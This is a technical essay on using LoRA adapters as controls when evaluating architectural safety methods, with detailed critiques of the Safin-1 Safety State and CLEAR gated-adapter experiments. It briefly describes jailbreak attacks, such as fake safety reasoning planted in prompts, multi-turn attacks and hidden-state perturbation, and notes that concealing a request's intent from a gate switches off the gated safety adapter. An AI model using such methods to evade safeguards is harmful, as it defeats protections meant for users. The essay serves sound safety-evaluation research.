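# LoRA fine-tuning as a control in AI safety training, and how to judge architectural gains against it

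## What LoRA is and what it controls for

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is an efficient way to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. It freezes the numbers the model has already learned (its weights) and trains two small matrices beside each weight matrix the researcher picks. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA* to save memory and storage. Safety researchers have since also used it as the control in experiments on a model's architecture, the arrangement of computations inside it.

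In these experiments, it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. Suppose a team attaches a new memory component to a chat model, trains the combination to refuse harmful requests, and finds that attackers now get harmful answers half as often. The component's design may have caused the improvement, but the same training examples might have done as much for the original model. Any extra parameters (trainable numbers) might also have worked as well, or the team may have tuned its own method for weeks and the alternative for an afternoon. The architectural gain is only the part of the improvement caused by the changed computation. To isolate it, the team needs a control, which is an arm of the experiment that differs from the tested arm only in the factor under test. Researchers usually try to provide one by training a LoRA adapter (LoRA's small set of trained matrices) on the same pretrained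 model (the backbone) with the same data.

### Safety training and its two scores

The simplest form of safety training is to collect harmful instructions, write a safe response to each, and fine-tune the model to produce those responses. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) used such pairs to compare LoRA with training the whole model. The wording of the responses matters a good deal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the usual safe response into a boilerplate refusal and a rationale. Models trained only on the rationales refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe. Changing the data alone produced this improvement, so a control has to be trained on the same data as the method it is compared with.

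Researchers score the result first by attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial or harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. They draw the requests from standard sets such as *HarmBench* (2024), which contains 510 distinct harmful behaviours. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines the rate as the number of violating responses under attack divided by the number of responses evaluated. It also reports the unsafe-response rate on the unmodified requests, since a model may answer some of those harmfully without an attack. Other studies give the attacker several attempts and count a request as broken if any attempt works, so more attempts raise the score even if the model is unchanged. If attempts are independent, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026). An automated judge usually decides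 what counts as harmful, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that a comparison can mislead if the judge errs at different rates on different models, even with everything else standardised. This is a concern for architectural claims because a new component could alter the length or style of answers as well as their content.

A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but would be useless. So researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often with prompts that only look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, a routine programming task. It also describes how stronger safety training can make a model refuse more of these requests. But one score can't be used to estimate the other. Across 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found over-refusal rates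 from 0.26% to 40.70% and almost no correlation with harmful compliance (r = −0.032). A claim that a new component made a model safer therefore needs both the ASR and the over-refusal rate, for the new model and for its control.

### The formula and the parameter count

A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Each one takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix W to give a new list. LoRA replaces W with

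W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is the original d × k matrix, which stays frozen. Training changes only A, an r × k matrix, and B, a d × r matrix, where r is the rank. A maps the k input numbers to r numbers, and B maps those to d numbers, so BA has the same shape as W but can shift the output in at most r independent directions. The constant α scales the adapter's contribution. Dividing α by r keeps the size of that contribution roughly steady when the rank changes, which, as Hu and colleagues note, reduces the need to retune other settings.

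Before training, LoRA fills A with small random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero and W′ equals W, so training starts from the original model. A cannot also be zero, because the training signal for each matrix passes through the other, and neither would ever change if both were zero. In practice, B changes first. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that changes in A barely affect the model while B is still very small. This initialization is valuable for a control because inserting the adapter does not change the model's behavior, so any difference at the end comes from training.

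The number of trained parameters per matrix is r × (d + k). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8:

- LoRA trains 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 parameters.
- The full matrix has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 parameters.
- The ratio is 0.39%.

Doubling a LoRA adapter's rank doubles its parameter count. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, a rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices has about 3 million parameters by Thinking Machines' count, and a rank-256 adapter has about 700 million. LoRA controls can therefore vary widely in size, and a reader needs the rank and the list of adapted matrices to know how large a control the new component was compared with.

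Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so a 175-billion-parameter model needs another 175 billion numbers for each task. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to GPT-3, a model of that size. Using rank 4 on two of the matrices in each attention layer, they cut the saved file for a task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes and the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

### How LoRA became the usual control

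Earlier methods than LoRA also trained a small add-on and left the rest of the model unchanged. Since 2019, researchers had inserted extra adapter layers, and others had trained a stretch of artificial input to go before the real input. Hu and colleagues objected that the extra layers slow a model down, by 20% to 30% in their test of GPT-2 medium on single short inputs, and that the trained input takes up room meant for the user's text. LoRA avoids both problems because one can add BA to W after training and run the model as before. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) calls LoRA the de facto standard for efficient fine-tuning.

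The same properties make LoRA suitable as a control. Because the backbone is frozen, the LoRA arm and the arm with the new component can start from the same weights and leave them unchanged. Researchers can adjust the rank to bring the adapter's size closer to the component's. Training takes little enough compute that a team can add the extra arm, and subtracting BA restores the original model.

For testing an architectural claim, LoRA's most important property is that the adapter merges into W, a feature that began as a convenience. A merged model has the same layers, matrix shapes and sequence of operations as the model before training, and differs only in some of its weights. LoRA therefore comes close to "the training without the architectural change", unlike an added layer or a trained stretch of input. It is also a strong baseline for safety. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*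 found ASR near zero on unseen attacks with little loss of general ability, and *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that LoRA largely preserved the reasoning ability that full fine-tuning reduced.

### What each comparison arm rules out

No single control addresses every alternative explanation. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026), a study of LoRA's two matrices, lists each control beside the alternative explanation it addresses. Researchers can do the same for a safety experiment with a new component.

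| Comparison arm | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | The backbone was already this safe | Data, added parameters, tuning, component |
| Untouched model with a safety prompt | Plain instructions would have been enough | Everything that training contributed |
| LoRA on the same data | Any training on these examples would have done it | Size, placement and tuning of the adapter |
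| Full fine-tuning on the same data | The LoRA control lost only because it was too small or sat in the wrong layers | Tuning; damage from changing every weight |
| New component, untrained | Inserting the part changed behaviour before it had learned anything | Data and tuning |
| New component, trained and then disabled | Training put the safety into the rest of the model | Whether another add-on would have done as well |

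The untouched model is the weakest of these baselines, but it is still necessary. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes LoRA fine-tuning on non-safety tasks with checkable answers. Harmfulness rose on average for one small Llama model, hardly changed for two 8-billion-parameter models, and fell for a Qwen model that had started out rather harmful. A team that trained a new component into that Qwen model on the same tasks could have reported a safety gain over the untouched version even if the component contributed nothing.

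Adding a prompt takes almost no work, so a component that performs no better than one is hard to justify. Prompts also have side effects. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), the prompt-based defence Self-Reminder left the refusal rate below 1% on ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised it by 8.34 percentage points on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

LoRA controls differ in how much they hold constant. *Safin-1* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, compares a trainable memory state with a rank-8 LoRA adapter. Both arms use the same starting checkpoint, data, optimiser, batch size and number of updates, and the memory state is switched off in the LoRA arm. Because LoRA replaces the memory state, the arms still differ in how many parameters they train and where those parameters are in the model. *CLEAR* (2026) tests a learned gate that determines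 when a safety adapter is active, using an always-active LoRA adapter of the same configuration as the control. This comparison is narrower because both arms contain an adapter and differ only in the gate and how it is trained.

Full fine-tuning removes the limit that LoRA's rank imposes. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets if the adapter covers all layers, so the two methods should perform similarly in many safety experiments. If they don't, I would suspect a problem with the LoRA set-up before crediting any component that outperformed it.

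Disabling the component is most informative when the backbone was trained along with it. If the model stays just as safe without the component, the safety comes from the backbone's weights. When the backbone is frozen, as in *Safin-1*, the test reveals little, because removing the memory state restores the checkpoint from before the safety training.

*UpSafe°C* (2025) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It changes the architecture of an existing model and compares the result with both the untouched model and ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On a hard set of harmless prompts, the untouched model fully refused 26.23%, the fine-tuned model 39.88% and the new architecture 30.11%. The new architecture therefore over-refused more than the untouched model but less than the fine-tuned one. The comparison with fine-tuning is the relevant one for an architectural claim, but the size of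 the gain depends on how refusals are counted. The new architecture also partially refused 9.70% of the prompts, against 0.98% for the fine-tuned model. If partial refusals are counted as refusals, its advantage shrinks from almost ten points to about one, and on a second benchmark from 6.3 points to 2.9. A partial refusal may still help the user, so it isn't obvious which count is right.

### Why beating LoRA is not enough

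A component that beats LoRA on the same data has beaten only LoRA with a particular rank, placement and learning rate (the size of each training step). Researchers most often try to rule out parameter count as the explanation. *D2-LoRA* (2026) compares a modified adapter at rank 32 with plain LoRA at rank 64, so that both train about 1.58 million parameters. Doubling LoRA's rank gained only 0.6 points, so the paper concludes that the design, not the parameter count, explains the modified adapter's advantage. This is reasonable evidence about capacity with 5,000 training examples, but it cannot show whether each adapter had a suitable learning rate.

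An experiment outside safety shows how different those two questions can be. *S0 Tuning* (Young, 2026) used a model that combines attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a running state from word to word, and trained the starting value of that state. With about 48 solved programming problems as training data, this method raised accuracy on held-out problems by 23.6 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for LoRA at rank 24. But the method trained 12.6 million parameters and LoRA only 4.7 million, so Young raised LoRA to rank 64, which matched the count exactly, and kept the learning rate and number of steps the same. With LoRA at rank 64, accuracy fell to 15.5 points below its level before training, and eight of ten runs showed a decline.

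Young interprets this as overfitting and as evidence that parameter count alone is not the explanation. The second conclusion seems fair. The 39-point gap at equal size is less convincing, because −15.5 cannot be the best that a rank-64 adapter can do. B starts at zero, so a small enough learning rate would have left the model about where it began, and a rank-64 adapter can represent any change that a rank-24 adapter can. In Young's defence, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate hardly depends on rank, though on datasets far larger than 48 examples. The comparison matched parameter counts, but the control was very likely badly trained.

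The two methods also acted on different parts of that model. LoRA adapted only the attention layers, while the new method acted on the recurrent ones. In a second model, where LoRA adapted both the attention and recurrent pathways, the two methods nearly tied, at 71.8% and 71.4% over three runs each. We would expect this if placement mattered, but it doesn't prove that placement explained the earlier gap, because the models were different.

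The new method needed a new value for its scaling constant to tie with LoRA on the second model. With the value carried over from the first model, it had gained only 8.3 points, which would have left it more than 20 points behind LoRA. LoRA is just as vulnerable to this mistake. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* puts LoRA's best learning rate at about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and warns that people who keep the full fine-tuning rate wrongly conclude that LoRA works poorly.

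## Safin-1's Safety State against a rank-8 LoRA adapter

Safin-1 is a family of language models with an added memory. Its developers at Shanghai AI Laboratory trained one small part of that memory, the Safety State, to make the models safer, and compared it with a rank-8 LoRA adapter trained on the same examples. *Safin-1* reports that the Safety State cut the average attack success rate (ASR) by 42.3% for the smaller model and 52.3% for the larger, relative to the same models before safety training, not to LoRA. ASR fell from 6.65% to 3.84% for the smaller model and from 5.89% to 2.81% for the larger, while LoRA reached 5.33% and 3.04%. At the larger size, the Safety State beat LoRA by 0.23 points on ASR and by much more on over-refusal.

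### How the memory works

Safin-1 builds on Qwen3.5, an open model in which three of every four layers are recurrent and the fourth is an attention layer. An attention layer keeps a record of every earlier token (a word or piece of a word), so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent layer compresses everything so far into a matrix S of fixed size. For each token t it computes a key k, a value v and a query q, which are all lists of numbers, and updates the matrix:

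S_t = αS_{t−1} + β(v_t − αS_{t−1}k_t)k_tᵀ

The factor α, between 0 and 1, scales down the old contents. The bracketed term is the difference between the value the layer should store under this key and the value the matrix currently returns for it, and β sets how much of that difference the update corrects. The layer reads the memory by multiplying the matrix by the query, S_t q_t. It can't recover anything that later tokens have overwritten.

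In *MARCH*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proposed saving old versions of the matrix S. Every 512 tokens, the layer stores a copy of S, which covers all the text up to that point. A special token inserted there reads the copy and produces a routing key κ, a short list of numbers that later tokens can use to find the copy. The special token carries what it read into the next layer, so the keys in later layers depend on the copy's contents.

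Each text token then produces a routing query ρ from its own internal representation x. The router scores every saved copy j, and also a null option (∅) that stands for "no saved copy":

s_j = ρ_t · κ_j

s_∅ = w · x_t + b

It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

π_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

The layer's output is the ordinary reading plus a weighted reading of the saved copies:

o_t = S_t q_t + Σ_j π_j A_j q_t

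A_j is the saved matrix. It is zero for the null option, so any weight on that option shrinks the added term. Safin-1 uses this mechanism in 16 of its recurrent layers and keeps only the four highest-scoring candidates for each token.

The Safety State adds a matrix, P, to the bank of each of those 16 layers. P has the same shape as a saved copy, but its values are learned in training rather than computed from the current text, and it is available from the first token. The router divides weight among P, the saved copies and the null option. During safety training the team froze everything except P, including the router. Training could therefore change how much weight P receives only indirectly, through the keys, which depend on what P contains in earlier layers.

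For the first 512 tokens of a conversation there are no saved copies, so P shares the routing weight only with the null option. P's weight is then 1/(1 + exp(s_∅ − s_P)), which is a half if the two scores are equal and about 12% if the null option scores 2 higher. Without a Safety State, the null option gets all the weight and the routed memory adds nothing to the output, so on a short harmful request the model in effect runs as an ordinary recurrent model until its answer takes the conversation past 512 tokens.

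### The experiment

The harmful half of the training data consists of 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, which Wang, Tu and colleagues assembled in *STAR-1* for models that reason before they answer. The Safin team added 915 harmless requests with helpful responses from a companion set. They used each conversation three times: alone, after 512 tokens of harmless conversation, and after 2,048 tokens. This gave 5,745 examples in which the memory bank held no saved copy, one, or several. The team repeated the conversations to teach the Safety State to work alongside other memories, but they also trained the LoRA adapter on all 5,745 examples.

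Both arms made one pass over the data in 37 updates. The learning rate peaked at 0.0003 after a short warm-up, then decayed to a tenth of that. The team compared the arms on two models, one with 4 billion parameters (4B) and one with 35 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for any token (35B-A3B). The team measured ASR on five sets of attacks, over-refusal on XSTest, and general ability on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. All scores below are percentages, and "before" means before safety training.

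| | 4B before | 4B Safety State | 4B LoRA | 35B before | 35B Safety State | 35B LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, average of five sets | 6.65 | 3.84 | 5.33 | 5.89 | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| ASR, FORTRESS only | 23.20 | 13.60 | 20.20 | 17.80 | 11.80 | 12.40 |
| ASR, average of the other four | 2.52 | 1.40 | 1.61 | 2.91 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 8.60 | 9.00 | 13.60 | 17.60 | 19.60 | 27.60 |

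The Safety State's ASR advantage at 4B comes almost entirely from FORTRESS, which contributes 1.32 of the 1.49 points. Across the other four benchmarks together, the two arms are nearly level. The paper gives no prompt counts, but the FORTRESS scores all move in steps of 0.2 points, as they would with 500 prompts. Assuming that count, the FORTRESS gap is 33 prompts at 4B and three at 35B. The 4B gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were included, but the 35B gap could easily be. LoRA had the lower ASR on WildJailbreak at both sizes. These results suggest that the Safety State was safer than this adapter at 4B and about equally safe at 35B.

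The over-refusal result is harder to dismiss. LoRA raised over-refusal by 5.00 points at 4B and 10.00 at 35B, while the Safety State raised it by 0.40 and 2.00. A method can lower its over-refusal by refusing less of everything, but that should raise its ASR, and the Safety State's average ASR was lower than LoRA's at both sizes. XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so the gap between the arms is roughly a dozen prompts at 4B and 20 at 35B. The gap favors the Safety State at both sizes, but repeated runs would make the result more convincing.

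Capabilities don't favour either arm consistently. Both arms lost ground on every test, by these amounts in percentage points:

| Loss in score | 4B Safety State | 4B LoRA | 35B Safety State | 35B LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 1.06 | 2.00 | 3.37 | 1.06 |
| MATH | 2.36 | 2.48 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 2.60 | 3.17 | 5.89 | 7.49 |
| MBPP (programming) | 1.00 | 2.60 | 4.20 | 1.80 |

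At 4B, the Safety State kept more of the model's performance than LoRA did on all four tests, though its lead on MATH was only 0.12 points. At 35B, it kept more on MATH and AIME, while LoRA kept more on MMLU-Pro and MBPP and had a slightly higher average (79.36 against 78.64).

At 35B, the Safety State lowered the model's score by 5.89 points on AIME and 4.20 on MBPP, though neither benchmark contains harmful tasks. Those scores should barely have moved if the router had given almost all the weight to the null option on harmless text. The team describes the Safety State as selectively invoked but does not report how much weight P received on harmful and harmless prompts, and these losses suggest that the router was not very selective.

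### What "training-matched" covers

The team calls its control training-matched, and the match is much closer than in many comparisons. The two arms shared a checkpoint, data, optimiser settings and a learning-rate schedule, and the saved copies and the router stayed active in the LoRA arm.

The team did not report how many parameters each arm trained, but the published dimensions allow an estimate. Qwen lists 32 value heads (parallel copies of the memory mechanism) in each recurrent layer, with a dimension of 128. If every head in the 16 layers has its own Safety State matrix, which is how the equations read, the total is

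16 × 32 × 128 × 128 = 8,388,608 parameters.

The Qwen specification for the 35B-A3B model gives the same head sizes, so the total there is the same.

The adapter's parameter count depends on which matrices it covers. At 4B, the team adapted the recurrent layers, the attention layers and the MLPs, the feed-forward blocks that follow each of them. With the recurrent and attention projections listed in MindStudio's *Qwen3.5 Simulation Support Design Document*, the total comes to about 16 million. It drops to about 14 million if the training software fuses neighbouring projections into one matrix, as vLLM, a program for running language models, does with some of them. At 35B, the team left out the MLPs, and the adapter had 6 to 8 million parameters.

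The Safety State was a little over half the adapter's size in the 4B model and slightly larger than the adapter in the 35B model. LoRA over-refused more at both model sizes, so parameter count probably doesn't explain the difference. Matching the parameter counts would have required a rank of 4 or 5 for the smaller model and between 8 and 11 for the larger.

The adapter's placement is a bigger worry. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when the adapter covers all the layers, but at 35B this adapter skipped the MLPs, which hold most of the model's parameters. The 35B control therefore had the weakest design, and it also over-refused the most. This may be a coincidence, since over-refusal was higher at 35B even before safety training, but the team reports no results from another placement that would show whether it is.

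The same learning rate has different effects in the two arms, so it may not suit both. With the Adam optimiser, each update moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most, so no parameter in either arm could move much more than 0.006 over this schedule. In the Safety State, this movement directly changes an entry of P. In the adapter, the change passes through the product of two matrices and is then multiplied by the scaling factor α/r, which is 32/8 = 4 here. The team had fine-tuned the whole model at a peak rate of 0.00001 in the preceding stage, so LoRA ran at 30 times that rate, whereas Thinking Machines' rule of thumb is about ten times. The earlier stage used different data and ran for far longer, so this comparison doesn't prove that the adapter's rate was too high. But too high a rate could plausibly cause an adapter to refuse harmless requests, and three or four extra runs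 would have tested this.

*Safin-1* reports no learning-rate search for either arm, no rank other than 8 and no repeated seeds. It does not name the judge that decided which answers were harmful. The adapter used a 16-bit numerical format and the Safety State a 32-bit one, but this probably mattered little because the optimiser kept its own running values in 32 bits.

### The place or the gate

Suppose the team had tuned both arms perfectly. The comparison would still combine two differences. In the paper's notation the query is q_t = W_q x_t, where W_q is a frozen matrix, so the Safety State's contribution to a layer is

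π_t P W_q x_t

and the adapter's contribution to each matrix it covers is

(α/r) B A x_t

The Safety State and the LoRA adapter are both learned matrices applied to the model's internal representation, but they differ in two ways. The Safety State acts only on the memory readings of 16 recurrent layers, while the adapter acts throughout the model. The Safety State also has a weight, π_t, that varies from token to token, whereas the adapter always applies at full strength. Either difference could explain low over-refusal. The variable weight is the more obvious candidate because it lets the model use its safety training less on harmless text, and *CLEAR* shows that such a weight can be added to an ordinary LoRA adapter.

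Two further runs would separate these explanations. One would keep the Safety State but fix π_t at a constant, which removes the gate without changing which part of the model is trained. If over-refusal then rose to LoRA's level, the gate would explain the difference. The other would restrict LoRA to the same 16 layers, to measure how much of its over-refusal came from changing the rest of the model.

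Unlike a fresh LoRA adapter, the Safety State can also change the model's outputs before any training. Even if P were all zeros, it would take some weight from the saved copies whenever there were any, weakening what the model retrieves from earlier text. A run with an untrained Safety State would show how much of the capability loss comes from this, but the team does not report one.

### LoRA in the follow-up model

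The same laboratory's next model hints at how much the over-refusal depended on the training recipe. In *Safin-1.5*, Zheng, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for attacks that worked on the current model, trained on them, and kept only updates that improved safety without much loss in instruction following or compliance with harmless requests. All these updates used rank-32 LoRA.

Applied to the 35B Safin-1 model, this procedure cut the ASR on H-CoT, an attack that plants fake safety reasoning in the prompt, from 82% to 6%. The share of harmless XSTest requests that the model fully answered fell from 88.40% to 85.60%. The rank-8 control had increased over-refusal by ten points while improving safety much less, so LoRA doesn't seem to make heavy over-refusal unavoidable. But the two results are not directly comparable, because the team used both H-CoT and XSTest to choose recipes and checkpoints,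 which inflates the later scores, and it scored XSTest differently. Even so, a LoRA arm selected partly for low over-refusal would have been a stronger baseline for the Safety State, provided that the Safety State was selected the same way.

The 82% also shows how easy the original attacks were. Safin-1 had an ASR of 64.78% on X-Teaming, in which the attacker adapts over several turns. The team does not say whether the Safety State was attached for these tests. The model's MMLU-Pro score of 77.10 is closer to the earlier score without the Safety State (75.98) than to the score with it (72.61), which suggests it was not attached. If so, nobody has reported how the Safety State or its LoRA control holds up against attacks that usually succeed. *Safin-1.5* keeps the Safety State in its design but includes no run without it, so its gains give no evidence about the Safety State either.

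### Whether the backbone is safer

The comparison so far concerns where to put safety training in a Safin-1 model. It does not show whether the routed memory makes a model safer to begin with, because the Safety State and the LoRA adapter sit on the same backbone. If that backbone were unusually safe, or unusually easy to make safe, both arms would benefit and the difference between them would not change.

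The cleanest test of the memory compares small models of about 0.8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens with and without the routing. Adding the routing to a standard recurrent design raised the average on commonsense questions from 40.1 to 41.5, on long-document tasks from 11.9 to 14.9, and on finding facts in a supplied text from 19.2 to 23.3. Removing the null option, which lets tokens ignore the memory, lowered the average from 51.33 to 45.98 on tests that hide a fact in a long text. But with another recurrent design, adding the routing lowered accuracy on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD from 38.64 to 33.58. Overall, the results are good evidence that the design works as a memory, but they don't show whether it improves safety, because none of the tests involves a harmful request.

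A second comparison of backbones does include safety tests. The team took Qwen3.5 at 4B and 35B, added the routed memory to one copy of each, and trained both copies further on the same 50 billion tokens of general text and about 30 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, some of it on safety. At 4B, average ASR was 6.65% with the memory and 7.25% without it. At 35B, it was 5.89% with the memory and 6.89% without it. Over-refusal changed by less than a point at either size. The 35B model with the memory did six points better on FORTRESS but worse on WildJailbreak (6.80% against 5.20%) and JailbreakBench (1% against 0%). With one run per model, this is weak evidence that the memory makes the backbone safer. The memory is empty for the first 512 tokens, so any benefit on a short exchange would have to come from how training with the memory changed the other weights.

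The baseline here is the team's retrained copy of Qwen3.5 4B, which scored 58.27 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 67.55 for Safin-1. Qwen reports 79.1 for the released model. The test settings may differ, but both models seem to have lost general ability during the further training. Some of Safin-1's advantage in general ability may therefore reflect a smaller loss rather than an improvement on the released model.

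The paper's opening figure mixes these questions together. Its 4B safety panel sets Qwen3.5 against Safin-1 with the Safety State attached, which changes the backbone and adds safety training in one step. The caption does not specify whether the Qwen3.5 model is the retrained copy or the released one. If it is the released one, the comparison also includes some 80 billion tokens of further training. Taking the retrained copy as the starting point, one can split the fall in average ASR using the scores the team reports elsewhere:

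| Change | 4B, points | 35B, points |
|---|---|---|
| From retrained Qwen3.5 to the Safin-1 backbone | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Safety training on that backbone through LoRA | 1.32 | 2.85 |
| The Safety State in place of LoRA | 1.49 | 0.23 |
| Total | 3.41 | 4.08 |

At 35B, about 70% of the total is improvement that the LoRA control also achieved. The backbone accounts for another quarter, and the Safety State's lead over LoRA for about 6%. The split at 4B is more favorable to the Safety State. All these figures come from single runs, and a better-tuned adapter would change how the gain is divided between LoRA and the Safety State.

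The most useful missing run is LoRA on the retrained Qwen3.5, with the same 5,745 examples. If that model were as safe as Safin-1 with LoRA, and refused no more harmless requests, the new backbone would have contributed nothing to safety training. This run would also compare the complete Safin-1 system with an existing model plus an adapter that takes little compute to train, which is probably the comparison developers care about.

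One could also train a safety state in ordinary Qwen3.5, which has recurrent layers too. Young's *S0 Tuning* does something close to this by training the recurrent state's starting value. The effect of that value fades as the text goes on, whereas the Safety State stays available throughout. If the trained starting value still gave ASR and over-refusal similar to Safin-1's, the recurrent state would be a good place for safety training even without saved copies or a router.

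## CLEAR: a safety adapter with a learned gate against LoRA applied everywhere

CLEAR (August 2026) tests the addition of a gate alone, whereas the Safin-1 comparison also changed where the training acts. CLEAR's gate is a small network that sets how strongly a LoRA safety adapter acts on each prompt. Earlier papers used similar ideas. In *SafeSwitch* (2025), a classifier that reads a model's internal states switches on a separately trained output layer for refusals. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) scales a safety adapter by a harm detector's score and adds an adjustable minimum strength in case the detector misses something.

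*CLEAR* reports that its adapter reduced ASR on HarmBench from 32.3% to 0.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was up to 7.1 points higher than with methods that change the model for every prompt. But ordinary LoRA reduced ASR to zero, so the case for the gate depends on how well it preserves the model's other abilities.

### How the gate works

With the gate, each adapted matrix computes

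W′x = Wx + g(α/r)BAx

where g is a number between 0 and 1. To produce g, the gate averages the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer) at three middle and late layers, and feeds the result through two small layers of its own. At g = 0 the model is exactly the untouched backbone, and at g = 1 the adapter acts at full strength.

The training data is WildJailbreak, a public set from which the team used 132,778 harmful and 128,781 harmless examples. Some of the prompts in each group are plain requests and others are written in the style of a jailbreak. The gate learns from the harmful and harmless labels by minimising

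−[y log g + (1 − y) log(1 − g)]

where y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The team weights this loss differently for the four kinds of prompt. It also adds a penalty when a harmful prompt and a harmless one that are hard to tell apart get scores that are too close. The adapter learns to write safe responses to the harmful prompts, with a further penalty (L2) that keeps its weights small. The backbone stays frozen.

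### What the gate adds to LoRA

The table gives the main results as percentages. The two refusal columns use XSTest, which also includes 200 unsafe prompts. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Model and method | HarmBench ASR | Refusal of unsafe prompts | Over-refusal | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untouched | 32.25 | 88.50 | 2.80 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| Llama-3-8B, full fine-tuning | 2.00 | 94.00 | 10.80 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
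| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 0.00 | 82.50 | 6.40 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, CLEAR | 0.50 | 92.50 | 4.80 | 73.46 | 63.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B, untouched | 9.50 | 48.50 | 4.80 | 46.47 | 56.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B, full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 90.00 | 5.20 | 38.06 | 55.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B, LoRA | 1.00 | 88.50 | 4.40 | 38.21 | 54.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CLEAR | 0.00 | 96.00 | 9.60 | 41.62 | 55.40 |

CLEAR's 7.1-point gain on GSM8K is over full fine-tuning. Its gain over LoRA is 6.7 points, which is still large, since LoRA lowered the Llama model's score by 8.3 points and CLEAR lowered it by 1.6. The difference in ASR is negligible. All the HarmBench scores are multiples of 0.25, as they would be with 400 prompts, so CLEAR probably gave two harmful answers and LoRA none. CLEAR also over-refused slightly less, by about four prompts.

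The results on Gemma are more mixed. CLEAR recovered only 3.4 of the 8.3 points that LoRA lost on GSM8K, and it over-refused more than twice as often as LoRA. Its over-refusal rate of 9.6% also seems unstable, because a separate comparison of gate designs, apparently on the same model, lists 14.4% for a gate of this type.

CLEAR also had the lowest MMLU score of the four Llama arms, which is odd because a closed gate leaves the backbone unchanged. The loss of 3.1 points means the gate was at least partly open on some of these questions. The gate's scores on MMLU and GSM8K would show how often this happened, and whether the mathematics gain comes from a closed gate.

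The HarmBench test seems to have used the requests as written, with no jailbreak added. This favours a gated method, because an attacker who hides a request's intent from the gate also switches off the adapter, which can't happen with always-on LoRA. Another test attacked the Gemma model by perturbing its hidden states directly, at three depths. CLEAR's ASR was 0.0%, 7.1% and 18.4%, against 54.0%, 48.0% and 31.0% for LoRA. But in the CLEAR arm, the gate's score also controlled a second defence, which pulls suspicious hidden states back towards those of harmless prompts, so the result can't be credited to the gated adapter alone.

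### Is the LoRA arm CLEAR with the gate open?

A control is nested when fixing one part of the tested method turns it into the control. CLEAR allows an unusually good nested control, because setting its gate g to 1 for every prompt gives an ordinary LoRA model. If both models also use the same trained matrices A and B, only the gate can explain a difference between them.

The LoRA arm in the paper comes close to this but is a separately trained adapter. It has the same rank (8), adapted matrices, learning rate, number of passes and effective batch size as CLEAR's adapter. But CLEAR's adapter learns only from the harmful prompts, while the LoRA arm trains on the whole set. CLEAR's adapter also has an extra penalty on its weights. The two arms therefore differ in the gate, the adapter's training data and the penalty.

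The penalty alone may account for a good part of the gain. When the team removed it on Gemma, CLEAR's GSM8K score fell from 41.62 to 40.26, a drop equal to 40% of its lead over LoRA. This result comes from one small model, but the team could easily have applied the same penalty to the LoRA arm.

The difference in data could matter more. The LoRA arm learned to imitate almost 129,000 answers to harmless prompts, which could easily change how a model works through a mathematics problem. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, an always-on adapter trained only on harmful prompts kept most of its model's general ability. That paper used different models and data, but its result makes the most important missing comparison an always-on adapter trained with the penalty on the harmful half of WildJailbreak.

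Running CLEAR's own adapter with g fixed at 1 would take no new training and would show how much this adapter depends on its gate, but it might overstate the gate's benefit. An adapter trained only on harmful prompts may refuse too much when it is always on, and a team that wanted an always-on adapter could have trained a better one.

### Labels, classifiers and constant strength

CLEAR's gate receives a label for every prompt, and the LoRA arm does not. This adds less information than it seems to, because LoRA's training data pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers, so most of the labels are already implicit in it. Labels alone also weren't enough to beat LoRA on Gemma, where a version of CLEAR trained with only the basic labelling loss had a worse ASR (3.25%), over-refusal rate (14.4%) and GSM8K score (36.85). But the full method also uses the four prompt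 types to weight its loss, and LoRA had no equivalent. To equalise the information, one could attach a classifier to the LoRA arm and train the adapter through it on the same labels and weights, without letting the classifier control the adapter's strength.

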